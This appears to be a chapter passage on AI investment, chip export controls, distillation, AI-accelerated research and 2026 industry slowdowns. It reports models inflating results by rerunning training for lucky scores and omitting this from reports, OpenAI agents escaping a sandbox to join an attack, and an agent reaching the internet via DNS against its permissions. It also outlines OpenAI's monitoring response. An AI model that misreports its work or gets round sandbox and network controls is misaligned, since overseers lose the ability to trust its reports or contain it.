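The day after R1 came out, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle. The partners planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The government contributed no money, though Trump promised to help with electricity. Elon Musk wrote that the partners didn't have the money, and they did still have to raise most of it. By September 2025 they had chosen sites for about 7 gigawatts of capacity, at a planned cost of more than $400 billion.

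Four older companies were already spending on a similar scale. These are the combined capital expenditures of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, from their accounts and forecasts:

| Year | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion |
| 2024 | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| 2026, as planned in February | about $650 billion |

The totals include some offices and Amazon's warehouses, but data centres account for most of the growth. These companies can pay for much of this spending with profits from advertising, shopping and software.

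OpenAI has no such profits. In March 2026 it completed a funding round of $122 billion, of which Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised $110 billion. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI, so some of their money returns to them as revenue, as Microsoft's did after 2019. If demand for AI is lower than expected, both companies could lose their investment as well as a customer.

Customers also provide some of the money. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration may come from changes in each company's share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI has 80% of their combined revenue and grows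 3.5-fold while Anthropic grows tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold. If they start with equal revenue, the total grows 6.75-fold, even though neither company is growing faster than before.

Earlier sponsors worked with far smaller amounts, even after adjusting for American consumer prices:

| Money | Original amount | In 2026 dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller grant for the Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | $7,500 | $90,000 |
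| AI at MIT's Project MAC, 1960s | $770,000 a year | $8 million a year |
| ARPA's speech programme, from 1971 | $3 million a year | $24 million a year |
| Strategic Computing Program, from 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | $3.3 billion |
| Donations to OpenAI | $130 million | $170 million |
| OpenAI's funding round, March 2026 | $122 billion | $122 billion |

OpenAI's round was about 37 times the planned budget of Strategic Computing. In 1965 I. J. Good doubted that anyone would pay more than £100 million, about $3 billion today, to build an ultraintelligent machine. OpenAI raised some 40 times that amount in one round. The comparison is imperfect because the early grants mostly paid people to look for ideas, whereas the new money mostly buys equipment that will be out of date within years. Today's investors also expect a return, unlike the Rockefeller Foundation.

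### Export controls and distillation

While the US government encouraged data centres at home, it tried to limit China's. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Under the first rules, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data less than half as quickly. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s and wrote software to make the most of the slow connections. The government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

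DeepSeek used chips that the first export rules had allowed, so R1's success is weak evidence about the later, stricter rules, though some people took it as proof that export controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. American policy has wavered. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allowed it again three months later. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, while opponents point out that chips are the main thing those developers lack.

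A Chinese company can also learn from American models without owning American chips. It can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller ones. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, this worked better than giving a small model the same reinforcement learning, and two of the resulting models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on some mathematics and programming tasks. In distillation, the small model has a worked answer to learn from at every token, while in reinforcement learning it receives only a score at the end.

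OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek has said it did not do so deliberately when pretraining V3, but the web pages it collected contained some answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

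Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use by competitors. Chinese officials defended it in talks that July, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. R1-Zero supports the second view. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, the model made its large gain in mathematics by learning from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying another model's answers.

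### AI that speeds up AI research

Programming is one of the skills this kind of training improves most, because software can test the results, and AI research involves a lot of programming. METR tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that this length rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, which is a doubling every four or five months.

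Longer tasks don't automatically mean faster research, so METR examined a company directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

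Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, by this estimate it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

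Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. The company had also been more reassuring in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

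Epoch AI got a much less impressive result when it asked models to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper describing the human method or could use the internet, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training. After Epoch corrected for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method didn't help at all.

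Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until one got a lucky score, which Fable described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training and still could not fully match it, so they had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies of unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

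These findings are compatible with METR's. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 of them programming, and AI makes the programming ten times faster. The project would then take 46 hours, so research would go 2.2 times as fast without AI contributing any ideas. Even instant programming would leave the other 40 hours, limiting the speedup to 2.5 times. A much larger speedup would require AI to do the parts of research that the models Epoch tested did badly. However, Epoch tested only one research problem, and it found that recent models scored far better than models would have a year earlier.

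### Attempts to slow down

OpenAI twice interrupted its training in 2026, each time after losing control of its own agents. In July thousands of them escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold. It was cautious partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy.

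Before the attack, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more capable AI investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the work. Monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic said at the time it had no need to slow down. The following month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

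The improvements did not hold for long. On 20 September an agent working on a search task, with no permission to use the internet, reached it through a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the agent used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run.

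These were real setbacks for a company in a close race, and the open letter of 2023 had achieved less. But OpenAI was repairing its security, not waiting for competitors or society to catch up, and it had released Astra by early October.

A longer slowdown would need several companies to act together, which creates a legal problem. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer, but not from separately reaching the same opinion. Public statements alone are therefore weak evidence of an agreement, though a detailed pact on when to train new models would be much easier to challenge in court. Amodei had asked the government for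 a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, but Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one.

The government can set limits without this problem, but so far it has asked companies for promises. On 29 September companies joined Trump in signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.
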